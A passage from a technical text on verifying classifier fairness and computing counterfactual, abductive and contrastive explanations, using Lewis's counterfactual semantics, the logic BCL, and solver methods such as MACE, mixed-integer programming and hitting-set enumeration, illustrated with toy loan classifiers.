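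### Applicants who cannot exist

A solver searches every input that the query permits, including inputs that describe no possible person. Suppose gender is a number g that is always 0 or 1, and a network accepts when

ReLU(g − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − g) ≥ 0.2

Both genders, encoded as g = 0 and g = 1, score 0.5, so the network accepts everyone. But if the query only requires g to lie between 0 and 1, the solver can set g = 0 for one copy and g = 0.5 for the other. The second copy scores 0, and the solver reports a violation that no pair of applicants could produce.

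Domain constraints exclude impossible inputs. Huang and colleagues require whole numbers where a feature takes only whole numbers. When several yes/no columns encode one category, exactly one must be "yes", so that nobody is both employed and retired. If the network receives rescaled features, the constraints need the same rescaling. Some inputs are impossible even though each value is possible on its own, such as an age of 20 with 30 years of employment. Fairify takes lower and upper limits for each feature from the training data. These limits do not exclude this combination, but an extra inequality such as "years employed ≤ age − 15" does.

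Constraints can also exclude too much. Both of LOAN RULE's violating pairs consist of people without property. If every past applicant owned property and the bank turned that pattern into a constraint, a verifier would prove the rule fair even though it would still reject Alice because of her gender.

Even a correct constraint can rule out the comparison that would reveal discrimination. Suppose an application form records whether someone is a husband or a wife, and the constraints require husbands to be male and wives to be female. Changing only a married applicant's gender then never gives a valid input, so a classifier that accepts all husbands and rejects all wives satisfies the formula. Adding the husband/wife feature to the list of protected attributes solves this by letting the query change both features together.

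## Counterfactual explanations as statements about the nearest inputs

LOAN RULE rejects Alice, who has a job but is neither male nor a property owner. If she asks the bank why, it might reply, "If you had owned property, we would have accepted you." This is a counterfactual conditional, a sentence of the form "if A were true, B would be true".

The philosopher David Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, gives a rule for when such sentences are true. He orders possible worlds by how much they differ from the actual one. A closest A-world is a world where A holds, provided that no other world where A holds is closer. The conditional is true exactly when

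B holds at every closest A-world.

The actual world is closer to itself than any other world is. So if A is already true, the conditional is true exactly when B is.

When a classifier's inputs are treated as worlds, the restriction to the closest ones matters because LOAN RULE also rejects owners without jobs. Alice has a job, and supposing that she owned property gives no reason to suppose that she lost her job. The closest input at which she is an owner therefore leaves everything else about her unchanged, and the rule accepts it. So "If Alice owned property, the bank would accept her" is true, but "If Alice owned property and had no job, the bank would accept her" is false. Lewis gives an everyday example in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*: if I had shirked my duty, no harm would have followed, but if you had shirked yours too, harm would have. If a counterfactual required B to hold at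 all A-worlds, adding a condition to A could not make a true counterfactual false, because B would also hold at the A-worlds that meet the condition.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such sentences to explain automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. An explanation of this kind lists some variables with their actual values, gives alternative values, and states the score the classifier would have returned for those alternatives with everything else unchanged. Ideally, it changes the values as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues want people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and they argue that none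 of this requires knowing how the classifier works inside.

A counterfactual explanation describes only the classifier, so it can be true even if the classifier's decisions are unreasonable. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. "If you had been born in another month, I would not have trusted you" correctly explains that trust.

In Lewis's rule, A is given, and closeness determines the worlds at which to check B. A bank explaining a decision has to choose A, and it uses closeness to do so. "If you had earned £1 million, we would have offered you a loan" may be as true as the sentence about £45,000, but it is a worse explanation because a smaller change would have been enough. The bank's task fits Lewis's scheme if acceptance is made the antecedent. A counterfactual explanation of a rejection is then a closest world at which the classifier accepts.

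### Binary input Classifier Logic

BCL, the logic of Liu and Lorini, can express Lewis's conditional and several kinds of explanation. Its formulas have the following grammar:

φ ::= p | t(c) | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | [X]φ

Here p is a yes/no feature, t(c) means "the decision is c", and X is a finite set of features. For LOAN RULE, "accept" and "reject" stand for t(accept) and t(reject).

A classifier model is a pair (S, f). S is a set of inputs, and each input is the set of features that are true of it, so Alice is {center, employed}. The function f assigns a class to every input in S. Truth at an input s works as follows:

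- p is true if s contains p.
- t(c) is true if f(s) = c.
- ¬ and ∧ have their usual meanings.
- [X]φ is true if φ is true at every input in S that agrees with s on all the features in X.

The operator ⟨X⟩ means "at some such input" and is short for ¬[X]¬, and [∅] means "at every input". S need not contain every combination of features; Liu and Lorini give the example of a constraint that excludes pregnant men.

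Negation works differently for features and decisions. ¬male means that the feature has the value "no", but ¬t(c) only means that the classifier's output is some class other than c. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) uses BCL with three outputs, 0, 1 and "?", so ¬t(1) means that the output is either 0 or "?".

The axioms of BCL treat [∅] as ordinary necessity, reduce every other [X] to it, and state that each input has exactly one class. For example, [male, owner] reject is true of Alice exactly when

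[∅] (¬male ∧ ¬owner → reject)

is true. Liu and Lorini prove these axioms sound and complete when there are finitely many features. With infinitely many, no finite formula can describe an input completely, so no axiom can state that two identical inputs receive the same class. Dropping that axiom does no harm, because no formula of the language can detect the difference.

### The conditional

To define closeness, Liu and Lorini count the features in X on which two inputs agree. The conditional φ ⇒X ψ, "if φ were true, ψ would be true, relative to X", is a formula built from the operators above:

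for every k from 0 to |X|: if maxSim(φ, X, k), then [Y](φ → ψ) for every Y ⊆ X with k features

where maxSim(φ, X, k) means that

⟨Y⟩φ holds for some Y ⊆ X with k features, and [Y]¬φ holds for every Y ⊆ X with more than k.

So k is the largest number of features in X that one can keep fixed while still making φ true. The conditional requires ψ to hold at every input that satisfies φ and keeps k features of X fixed. These are the closest φ-inputs, so the definition agrees with Lewis's rule. When X contains all features, one writes φ ⇒ ψ.

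Take the following conditional for Alice, "if male or owner, then accepted":

(male ∨ owner) ⇒ accept

The value of k is 3, because the antecedent is false if Alice keeps all four of her features but true if she differs only in gender or only in property. There are four ways to keep three features. If gender may vary, the only input that satisfies the antecedent is a man who otherwise matches Alice. If property may vary, it is an owner who otherwise matches her. The rule accepts both. If only center or only employment may vary, no input satisfies the antecedent. The conditional is therefore true, although the rule rejects many men and owners who have no job.

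In Liu and Lorini's paper, the antecedent of this formula is ¬male ∨ ¬owner, but the accompanying text reads "if Alice was a male or an owner". The formula must be a misprint, because Alice already satisfies ¬male ∨ ¬owner. The closest input is therefore Alice herself, whom the rule rejects, so the printed conditional is false. A later example contains the same mistake with "male".

A conditional with "or" in its antecedent can mislead even without a misprint. Consider

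(owner ∨ (male ∧ ¬employed)) ⇒ accept

The formula is true because the closest input is Alice as a property owner, at distance 1, while a man without a job is at distance 2. But someone who hears "if you had owned property, or had been a man without a job, we would have accepted you" will conclude that unemployed men get loans. Lewis acknowledges that English sentences of this kind behave oddly. A bank that wants to offer alternatives should therefore state a separate conditional for each one.

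The choice of X also needs care, because features left out of X don't affect how close two inputs are. With X = {male, owner}, "if Alice were male, the bank would accept her" becomes false, because a man without a job or property is then as close to her as one with a job. Other inputs may even be as close to an input as it is to itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, ruling this out guarantees that "if A, then B" is true whenever A and B are both true. The relative conditional lacks that guarantee. For X = {male}, "if Alice were not male, she would be employed" is false, although she is an employed woman.

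Girard and Triplett (2016), in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*, also attach a set to the conditional, but their set contains formulas whose truth values must not change. When it is empty, their conditional is the ordinary counterfactual, whereas an empty X in BCL makes all inputs equally close, so the conditional covers every input that satisfies the antecedent.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

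An abductive explanation is a minimal set of an input's feature values that forces the decision. In BCL, a conjunction λ of feature values abductively explains the decision c when

λ ∧ [features of λ] t(c) ∧ ⟨features of λ except p⟩ ¬t(c) for every feature p in λ

For Alice, this holds for "not male and not owner". If her gender and lack of property stay fixed, the rule rejects her whatever her other two features are. If only her lack of property stays fixed, she could be an employed man, whom the rule accepts. If only her gender stays fixed, she could be an employed owner, whom the rule also accepts. Unemployment would also force a rejection, but it cannot explain hers because she has a job.

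When there are finitely many features, every decision has an abductive explanation. One can find it by starting with the complete description of the input, which trivially forces the decision, and removing features until removing any other would allow a different decision.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of feature values whose change can alter the decision. The formula is

λ ∧ ⟨features outside λ⟩ ¬t(c) ∧ [features outside λ, plus p] t(c) for every feature p in λ

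The middle part requires that the decision can change while everything outside λ stays fixed. The last part requires that the decision can no longer change if any one feature of λ is also fixed. For Alice, the only two contrastive explanations are "not male" and "not owner". The table adds a man with a job and property, whose explanations differ in size.

| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
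|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | reject | not male and not owner | not male; not owner |
| Man with a job and property | accept | employed and male; employed and owner | employed; male and owner |

In the table, as in general, every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of the same decision. If the two had no feature in common, one could change all the features in the contrastive explanation while keeping those in the abductive explanation, which force the decision, and the decision would have to both change and stay the same.

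The man's second contrastive explanation, "male and owner", is not a nearest change, because the rule would also reject him if he only lost his job, which changes one feature instead of two. It still counts as contrastive because "minimal" here means that no part of the change would be enough. We could instead call one input closer than another when it changes only some of the features the other changes and nothing else. Losing the job and changing both gender and property are then incomparable, and contrastive explanations correspond exactly to the closest inputs with a different decision. Liu and Lorini leave such a definition of distance to future work. Lewis describes theories of counterfactuals that allow incomparable worlds and shows that, with finitely many worlds, their true conditionals are exactly those that stay true however one fills in the missing comparisons.

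### Contrastive explanations imply conditionals

Write λ̄ for λ with every value reversed. Liu and Lorini prove that if λ contrastively explains c, then

t(c) ∧ (λ̄ ⇒ ¬t(c))

is true, as long as λ contains at least one feature. The proof has four steps:

1. By the last part of the definition, every input that keeps the features outside λ and at least one feature of λ has the decision c. The present input s is one of these, so t(c) is true.
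2. By the middle part, some input s′ agrees with s outside λ and has another decision.
3. If s′ agreed with s on any feature of λ, its decision would be c. So s′ reverses all of λ and nothing else.
4. Any other input that satisfies λ̄ also reverses all of λ but changes something else as well. So s′ is the only closest λ̄-input, and its decision is not c.

The converse fails. Liu and Lorini give a model with two features, p and q, whose classifier returns 0 when both are true and 1 in the other three cases. At the input {p, q}, "if neither p nor q were true, the decision would not be 0" is true. But "p and q" is not a contrastive explanation, since reversing p alone changes the decision. LOAN RULE contains a copy of this model, with p as "not male" and q as "not owner". Among employed applicants who live in the center, the rule rejects only Alice, for whom both are true. "If Alice were a man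 who owned property, the bank would accept her" is true, but either change alone would be enough.

Liu and Lorini also state that for a single feature, the contrastive explanation and the conditional are equivalent. This holds only if S contains every combination of features. The equivalence fails in the earlier example of a classifier that accepts husbands and rejects wives, if all applicants are married and the constraints allow only male husbands and female wives. For a wife, the closest male input is a husband, so "if she were male, the classifier would accept her" is true. But no permitted input differs from hers in gender alone, so "not male" is not a contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanation has to contain both features.

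### Biased decisions

Let NF be the set of non-protected features. Liu and Lorini define a biased decision by the formula

Bias(c) = t(c) ∧ ⟨NF⟩ ¬t(c)

A classifier's decision c on an input is biased if some input with the same non-protected features receives a different decision. When gender is protected, LOAN RULE makes biased decisions for Alice and the three other employed applicants without property. A classifier satisfies the attribute-change formula exactly when none of its decisions is biased.

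A decision is biased exactly when it has a contrastive explanation that contains only protected features. For one direction, such an explanation directly provides an input that differs only in protected features and has another decision. For the other, take all the inputs that reveal the bias and pick one for which no other changes only part of the same features. The features it changes form a contrastive explanation. (As above, an explanation must contain at least one feature.)

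A contrastive explanation can expose bias, but doesn't always. "Not owner" is a correct contrastive explanation of Alice's rejection, and a bank that gives her only this explanation tells the truth without mentioning gender. Liu and Lorini point out that it is also more practical advice, because buying property is easier than changing gender. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different explanations, which would help here if one of them concerned gender.

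Abductive explanations are harder to choose selectively. If a set of non-protected features forced a decision, every input that shared those features would receive the same decision, and the decision would not be biased. Hence every abductive explanation of a biased decision contains a protected feature. Conversely, if a decision is not biased, the non-protected features force it, and dropping the unnecessary ones leaves an abductive explanation with no protected feature. An applicant who wants to contest a decision as biased therefore learns more from an abductive explanation than from a contrastive one that the bank chooses.

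### When no input is nearest

In BCL, if any input satisfies the antecedent, a closest such input exists, because the number of features on which two inputs agree is a whole number between 0 and |X|. With continuous features, there may be no closest input.

SMALL NETWORK, which accepts exactly when x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 and x2 ≥ 0.6, is locally robust around the accepted applicant (0.8, 0.7) up to an L∞ distance of 0.1. It rejects (0.8, 0.59) at distance 0.11 and (0.8, 0.599) at distance 0.101. Rejected inputs come arbitrarily close to distance 0.1, but none lies at exactly 0.1, so there is no nearest rejected input.

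Lewis calls the assumption that there is always a closest A-world the Limit Assumption. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, he rejects it with the example "if I were over 7 feet tall". For any world where he is over 7 feet tall, there is a closer one where he exceeds 7 feet by half as much. If there is no closest A-world, then any statement holds at "every" closest A-world, so the simple rule makes every conditional that begins "if A" true. It would then be true that if Lewis were over 7 feet tall, he would "bump [his] head on the sky". The same rule would make it true that if SMALL NETWORK rejected the applicant (0.8, 0.7), the applicant's income would be zero.

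Lewis therefore prefers another truth condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes as follows. "If A were true, B would be true" holds when some world with A and B is closer than any world with A but not B, or when there are no A-worlds at all. For SMALL NETWORK, this gives sensible answers:

- "If the network rejected the applicant, x2 would be below 0.6" is true. The input (0.8, 0.59) lies at distance 0.11, while any rejected input with x2 of at least 0.6 is more than 0.2 away.
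- "If the network rejected the applicant, x2 would be 0.59" is false, because x2 = 0.595 gives a closer rejection.
- "If the network rejected the applicant, x2 would be at least 0.59" is true, and it stays true with 0.599, 0.5999 or any other number below 0.6.

According to these answers, if the network rejected the applicant, x2 would be below 0.6 but also at least as large as every number below 0.6, which is impossible. Each conditional is true, and any finite number of their consequents are consistent, but all of the consequents together are not. Lewis acknowledges that his condition allows this and accepts it because the Limit Assumption conflicts with natural ways of measuring closeness.

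The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defends the Limit Assumption by arguing that very small differences do not count in most contexts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the bank records both features to two decimal places, the nearest rejections are at distance 0.11, with x2 = 0.59. This is a reasonable answer for applicants, who have no use for a repayment history of 0.5999.

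The problem depends on which class includes the boundary. SMALL NETWORK accepts a score of exactly 0.2, so every rejected applicant has a nearest accepted input, and a bank that explains only this network's rejections will not meet the problem. The bank would meet it if the network required a score above 0.2.

### When many inputs are nearest

SMALL NETWORK rejects the applicant (0.5, 0.65), whose features add up to 1.15, less than the 1.2 needed for acceptance. Under L1, the nearest accepted inputs are at distance 0.05. Adding 0.05 to income, adding it to repayment history, or dividing it between them in any proportion reaches one of these inputs, so all the points on the line segment from (0.55, 0.65) to (0.5, 0.7) are tied.

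Lewis's rule requires B to hold at every closest A-world, so all tied inputs count. "If the network accepted the applicant, the features would add up to 1.2" is true. "If the network accepted the applicant, income would be higher" and "If the network accepted the applicant, income would not be higher" are both false, because income is unchanged at (0.5, 0.7) but higher at another tied input. Lewis denies a "would" sentence with a "might" sentence, so in this case, if the network accepted the applicant, income might be higher, and it might not be.

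Stalnaker's theory allows only one closest world. Either B or its negation holds there, so one of the two "would" sentences about income must be true. When worlds appear to tie, he treats closeness as vague. Which sentence is true then depends on how one breaks the tie, so neither is definitely true. The dispute has little effect on what a bank can assert, because a conditional is true on Lewis's theory exactly when it is true on Stalnaker's under every way of breaking the ties. On both theories, "you would have needed an income of 0.55" is an overstatement, since a better repayment history would have been enough.

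Liu and Lorini use the conditional in a similar way for a classifier that may abstain. The classifier's approximate decision for an input is c if the conditional "had the classifier made a definite decision, its decision would have been c" is true. Suppose the bank has no rule and has decided only two cases. It accepted a man who otherwise matches Alice and rejected a woman who differs from her only in having no job. Both cases differ from Alice's in one feature, but they received different decisions, so there is no approximate decision for her. When all the nearest cases agree, the method resembles nearest-neighbor classification, which assigns a new case to the class of the most similar known ones.

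Ties also depend on the distance measure. Under L∞, (0.5, 0.65) has only one nearest accepted input, (0.525, 0.675). If distance is the number of changed features, changing only income to any value from 0.55 to 1 ties with changing only repayment history to any value from 0.7 to 1. Under a weighted L1 distance that counts a change in income double, the only nearest accepted input is (0.5, 0.7).

Wachter and colleagues observe that philosophers have long debated how to measure distance between worlds without reaching agreement. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, argues that appealing to "the most similar" worlds has general structural problems, both with "the most" and with "similar". A bank can at least publish its distance measure, which nobody can do for ordinary conversation. But the measure still needs justification, because it determines whether the bank tells an applicant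 to earn more or to improve a repayment record.

### What BCL leaves out

BCL covers only yes/no features, but one can describe income by a series of them, such as "at least 0.1" and "at least 0.2", and exclude impossible combinations from S. Two incomes then differ on as many features as there are thresholds between them, so counting the differing features approximates the L1 distance. But the logic cannot distinguish two incomes that lie between the same adjacent thresholds, and finer steps require more features. Algorithms that search for nearest inputs can work with numbers directly.

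The logic also assumes that the classifier is known, although checking some explanations requires only a few of its decisions. To check that "not male" contrastively explains her rejection, Alice needs only two decisions, her own and the one for a man who otherwise matches her. To check that "not male and not owner" forces the rejection, she needs the decision for every combination of the other features. With two other features that means four inputs, and each further feature doubles the number.

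*A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) extends BCL to unknown classifiers. Its models contain a set of classifiers compatible with what a person knows. A second operator, □F, means "for every classifier in this set, at the present input". The person knows an explanation if it is correct for all of these classifiers.

In their example, a conference uses a classifier to select papers by four features: significance, originality, clarity and anonymity. An author knows only that it accepts papers with all four, that adding a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and that it rejects papers that are not anonymous. It accepts her paper, which is significant, original and anonymous but not clear. If the classifier accepts exactly the anonymous papers that are original or clear, the abductive explanation is "original and anonymous". If it accepts exactly the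 papers that are significant and anonymous, the explanation is "significant and anonymous". Neither explanation is correct for both classifiers. All three features together guarantee acceptance under both, but they are not minimal under either. So the author cannot identify an abductive explanation of her acceptance, although she could if she fully knew the classifier, since it has finitely many features.

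She can learn more if the conference announces that it accepts all papers that are original and anonymous, because she can then discard every classifier that rejects such a paper. She then knows that some part of "original and anonymous" explains her acceptance, but not necessarily which part, since anonymity alone might be enough.

A person may also know the classifier but not the whole input. Liu and Lorini sketch an extension for this case, with an operator K for what can be known from the observed features. If a woman who owns property forgets to state whether she has a job, the observed features don't determine LOAN RULE's decision, but they do guarantee that she will be accepted if she has a job.

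Finally, BCL contains no causal links between features. Lewis doubts that one can change a single fact about the real world and leave the rest alone: "Differences never come singly, but in infinite multitudes." If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, his ambitions or his orders would have had to be different too. An input to a classifier is only a list of values, so one can change a single entry. This makes the conditionals easy to evaluate, but they describe what the classifier would do with a different list, not what would happen if someone's life changed. SMALL NETWORK would accept the applicant (0.5, 0.65) if her income rose to 0.55 and her repayment history stayed the same. If she raises her income by starting a business on credit and her repayment history falls to 0.55, the network will reject her however much she earns. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income together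 with changes in career to keep an explanation realistic. That requires information about how one affects the other, which neither the classifier nor BCL provides.

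## Computing counterfactual explanations with solvers

SMALL NETWORK accepts exactly when x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 and x2 ≥ 0.6, so it rejects an applicant with an income of 0.8 and a repayment history of 0.5. Under L1 distance, the nearest input it accepts is (0.8, 0.6). To say that x′ is a nearest input to x0 with another class is to make two claims:

C(x′) ≠ C(x0)
∀x: |x − x0| < |x′ − x0| ⇒ C(x) = C(x0)

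We can check the first claim by running the network on x′. Here x′ = (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.2, which is enough. The second claim is local robustness around x0 with "<" in place of "≤", so a verifier can decide it. It holds here because every applicant closer than 0.1 to x0 has a repayment history below 0.6.

The distance to the nearest change of class is therefore also the limit of local robustness. Let r be the largest number such that no input with another class is closer to x0 than r. The classifier is robust at every ε below r but not at any ε above r, since some input within ε then has another class. At ε = r, robustness fails only if an input with another class lies at distance exactly r. Under L∞, r is 0.1 around both (0.8, 0.5) and the accepted applicant (0.8, 0.7). Robustness at 0.1 fails around (0.8, 0.5) because the network accepts (0.8, 0.6), but it holds around (0.8, 0.7) because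 every rejected input is more than 0.1 away.

### Two ways to search

A solver that only answers yes or no can still find the distance by binary search. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, built the tool MACE on this idea. It translates the classifier, the distance and any extra conditions into one formula and asks an SMT solver whether some input within distance δ has another class. After each answer it halves the range in which r can lie. For the applicant (0.8, 0.5), starting with a range from 0 to 1, the search goes as follows:

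| δ | Accepted input within δ? | Remaining range for r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | yes | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | no | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 0.094 | no | 0.094 to 0.125 |
| 0.109 | yes | 0.094 to 0.109 |

Each "yes" comes with an accepted input, and each "no" proves that no input within the queried distance is accepted. Ten queries narrow the range to less than 0.001, and seventeen to less than 0.00001. The result may be slightly farther away than the closest accepted input, as (0.8, 0.605) is after the six queries above, but the search also bounds the error.

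The other method makes the distance the objective of a mixed-integer program. The solver minimises d1 + d2 subject to

−d1 ≤ x1 − 0.8 ≤ d1
−d2 ≤ x2 − 0.5 ≤ d2
z ≥ 0.2

and the equations of the network. If x1 ≥ x2, an accepted input has z = 2·x2 − 1, so x2 must rise to 0.6, at a cost of 0.1. If x1 ≤ x2, the two features must first close the gap of 0.3 between them, which costs at least 0.3. The solver can discard this second case as soon as it has found (0.8, 0.6). Raising income alone never helps this applicant, whose score stays at 0.

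*Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) also tests a search that starts with a tiny distance, doubles it until an input with another class appears, and then does a binary search in the last interval. Small distances make the queries easier because more ReLUs are either always active or always inactive. For example, within L1 distance 0.16 of (0.8, 0.5), both ReLUs of SMALL NETWORK are always active, so the problem is linear. Starting from 0.01, the doubling search finds an accepted input when the distance reaches 0.16, without splitting on either ReLU.

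Neither method avoids the worst-case difficulty of the problem. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) cites an earlier result for ReLU networks with n neurons under L1 distance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual within a factor of roughly ln n (about 7 for 1,000 neurons) of the smallest distance. The paper adds its own hardness results for approximate answers, which also cover additive tree models and nearest-neighbor classifiers.

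Because of rounding, the program that runs SMALL NETWORK rejects the exact optimum (0.8, 0.6). A bank should therefore run that program on every explanation before sending it out, or require a score slightly above the threshold.

### From MACE to the solvers of 2026

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on three datasets about income, credit and reoffending, with 500 unfavorable decisions for each classifier. MACE found an explanation every time, and its explanations were on average 70%, 75% and 21% closer than those of competing methods, one of which picks the most similar person in the data who received the other decision. For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, MACE took less than two minutes on average. But for a neural network with only 20 hidden neurons, the average reached more than 12 hours under L1 on the income data.

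Mixed-integer programming removed much of this running time. On networks of the same size, Mohammadi and colleagues found their methods much faster than MACE. Their methods were also faster than DiCE, a program that uses gradients to search for counterfactuals, and found closer counterfactuals. DiCE found no explanation for 2 of the 500 people in the income data. The guarantees of the mixed-integer methods do not always hold in practice, because on larger networks numerical errors sometimes made the solver miss an explanation or return one that was too far away.

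*CONFEX* (2025) notes that mixed-integer solvers cannot represent a final softmax or sigmoid layer exactly but can leave it out, since the scores that enter it already determine the class.

For tree ensembles, exact search now takes seconds. A decision tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so two incomes between the same neighboring thresholds lead to the same decision. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) uses this in a tool called CPCF, which chooses an interval for each feature instead of an exact number. The paper compares CPCF with the mixed-integer method OCEAN, MACE and a method based on MaxSAT. A MaxSAT solver satisfies all the mandatory clauses of a logical formula and minimizes the total weight of the optional clauses it violates.

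On random forests of 100 trees that average their scores, CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, and OCEAN's ranged from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. MaxSAT did best on forests where each tree casts one vote, because a majority vote is easy to express in Boolean logic. MACE, which cannot handle boosted trees, came first in one of 3,380 comparisons.

Khouna and colleagues give a reason to accept the extra computation that exact methods need. Heuristic methods can overshoot the smallest change by a factor of more than ten, and the size of the overshoot varies from person to person. Two rejected applicants may be equally close to acceptance while the bank tells one of them to do far more than necessary.

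### Changes a person can make

The nearest accepted input may be useless as advice. Feasibility constraints limit which changes a person can make, and plausibility constraints limit which inputs may result. Both enter the query as extra conditions:

∃x: |x − x0| ≤ δ ∧ C(x) ≠ C(x0) ∧ Feasible(x0, x) ∧ Plausible(x)

A feature that cannot change gets the condition xj = x0j, and one that can only increase, such as age, gets xj ≥ x0j. The domain constraints from fairness queries can be added unchanged. If the applicant (0.8, 0.5) cannot change a past repayment record, the condition x2 = 0.5 makes the query unsatisfiable at every distance. This proves that no change in income will lead to acceptance, whereas a heuristic search that finds nothing would not prove it.

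With these conditions, a proof of local robustness at ε still shows that every feasible explanation is more than ε away from the input, but a failure of robustness no longer guarantees that a feasible one lies within ε.

Karimi and colleagues measured how much such a constraint increases the distance to the nearest counterfactual. For a random forest trained on the income data, 20.4% of the nearest counterfactuals under L1 changed the person's age, and some made the person younger. When they forbade any change of age in these cases, the distance doubled on average. They conclude that the forest depends heavily on age, which may be unfair. A bank that sees only feasible explanations could miss this dependence, so it is worth running the search without the constraint too.

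Plausibility is harder to express as a constraint. Khouna and colleagues use an isolation forest, a set of random trees that keep splitting the data. Unusual records end up alone after only a few splits, so a short average path marks an outlier. Adding this constraint raised the share of CPCF's explanations that counted as plausible from between 18% and 96%, depending on the dataset, to 100%. The median time rose to between 9.3 and 43.4 seconds. The constraint guarantees the 100%, so that figure is not evidence that the explanations describe people who could exist. Whether they do depends on the isolation forest, which Khouna and colleagues set to treat a tenth of the training data as outliers.

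### Enumerating explanations with hitting sets

A nearest input gives one explanation, but an applicant may want all of them. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each, and it is minimal if every element is needed. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use the known duality that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

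As shown above, any set of features that forces the decision shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation forces the decision, because the remaining features do not contain a complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot change the class.

For Alice, whom LOAN RULE rejects, the contrastive explanations are {gender} and {property}. The only minimal set that hits both is {gender, property}, which is her abductive explanation. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit {gender, property} are {gender} and {property}, her contrastive explanations.

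A solver that knows none of these explanations can find them by proposing hitting sets and testing them:

1. With no contrastive explanations known, the smallest hitting set is empty. Fixing nothing does not force a rejection, and the solver returns an accepted applicant, say an employed man with property. Restoring Alice's lack of property leaves him accepted, but restoring her gender as well does not. So {gender} is a contrastive explanation.
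2. The smallest set that hits {gender} is {gender}. Fixing it does not force a rejection either, because the rule accepts an employed woman with property. This gives {property}.
3. The smallest set that hits both is {gender, property}. Fixing these two features forces the rejection, so they form an abductive explanation.
4. Every other hitting set contains this one, so the search is complete.

According to Vidal and Ferry, finding one abductive explanation takes a number of checks proportional to the number of features, since one can try to drop each feature once. Finding one with the fewest features requires hitting-set optimisation.

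Listing all the nearest inputs, as Lewis's conditional requires, can take much longer than finding one. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this on 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles, measuring distance by the number of changed features. Five minutes were not enough in 428 cases. In the others, they found between 1 and 17,697 nearest inputs per prediction, with a median of 19. Finding a single contrastive explanation took 0.8 seconds on average.

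### Explanations that leave room for error

The applicant (0.8, 0.5) who aims for (0.8, 0.6) has no room for error, because the network will reject a repayment history of 0.59. With continuous features this is the normal situation, since a nearest input lies at the edge of its class. To tolerate errors of up to ρ, an explanation must satisfy

∃x′ ∀x: |x − x′| ≤ ρ ⇒ C(x) = accept

with x′ as close to x0 as possible. For a given x′, this is local robustness around x′. The solver also has to find x′, however, and "for all" inside "there exists" makes the problem harder than the earlier queries.

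One approach alternates between proposing a counterfactual and checking that the network accepts every input within ρ of it. With ρ = 0.05 in L∞ distance, the first proposal, (0.8, 0.6), fails because the network rejects (0.75, 0.55), which is 0.05 lower in both features. The solver adds the condition that the network must accept the next proposal even when both features are lowered by 0.05, and finds (0.8, 0.65). The network accepts every input within 0.05 of this point, so the search ends. The applicant has to improve by 0.15 instead of 0.1.

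A bank may also retrain its classifier before the applicant returns. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) handles this by replacing each weight of the network with an interval and computing a lower bound on the score. If the bound is above the threshold, every network with weights in those intervals accepts x′.

Suppose retraining can move each weight and constant in the two ReLU formulas of SMALL NETWORK by up to 0.01, including the constant 0 in the second. At (0.8, 0.6), the first ReLU is at least 0.376 and the second at most 0.224, so the score may fall to 0.152 and the applicant may be rejected. At (0.8, 0.65), the lowest possible score is 0.251, so the applicant is still accepted after any such retraining. If each input can also be off by 0.05, however, the applicant may end up at (0.75, 0.6), which some of the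 retrained networks reject.

The guarantee covers only what *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) calls a pre-defined set of plausible model changes, and small intervals around the old weights are a doubtful choice for that set. Swapping the two hidden neurons of SMALL NETWORK, along with their output weights, changes several weights a lot but doesn't change any decisions. Retraining from a new random start can also give very different weights with similar decisions, or change the decisions for applicants near the boundary. The guarantee is more convincing when a bank only fine-tunes its existing network and can measure how far the weights usually move.

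Ignatiev and colleagues verify a related guarantee, in which some of the other features may take any value. Alice could receive the explanation "if you owned property and kept your job, we would accept you whatever your gender and address". To compute it, their method first finds a contrastive explanation and a corresponding changed input. It then searches for an abductive explanation of the new decision that includes all the changed features, and any feature outside that explanation can take any value.

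| Classifier | Average time | Free features | Explanations with no free feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | 2.1 s | 58.3% | 0.2% |
| Neural networks | 0.3 s | 17.4% | 21.8% |
| Neural networks, larger margin | 0.4 s | 22.2% | 11.8% |

In the last row, the solver picks new values for the changed features that put the score as far from the boundary as possible. The guarantee was already much weaker for neural networks with only 24 hidden neurons than for trees. The method treats each feature as either completely fixed or completely free, which suits yes/no features better than numerical ones. For the explanation (0.8, 0.6), income cannot be free, because the network would reject an income of 0.5. The method has to fix it at 0.8, although any income of at least 0.6 would do. The method also does not cover small errors in the changed features or a retrained classifier.

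### Are they adversarial examples?

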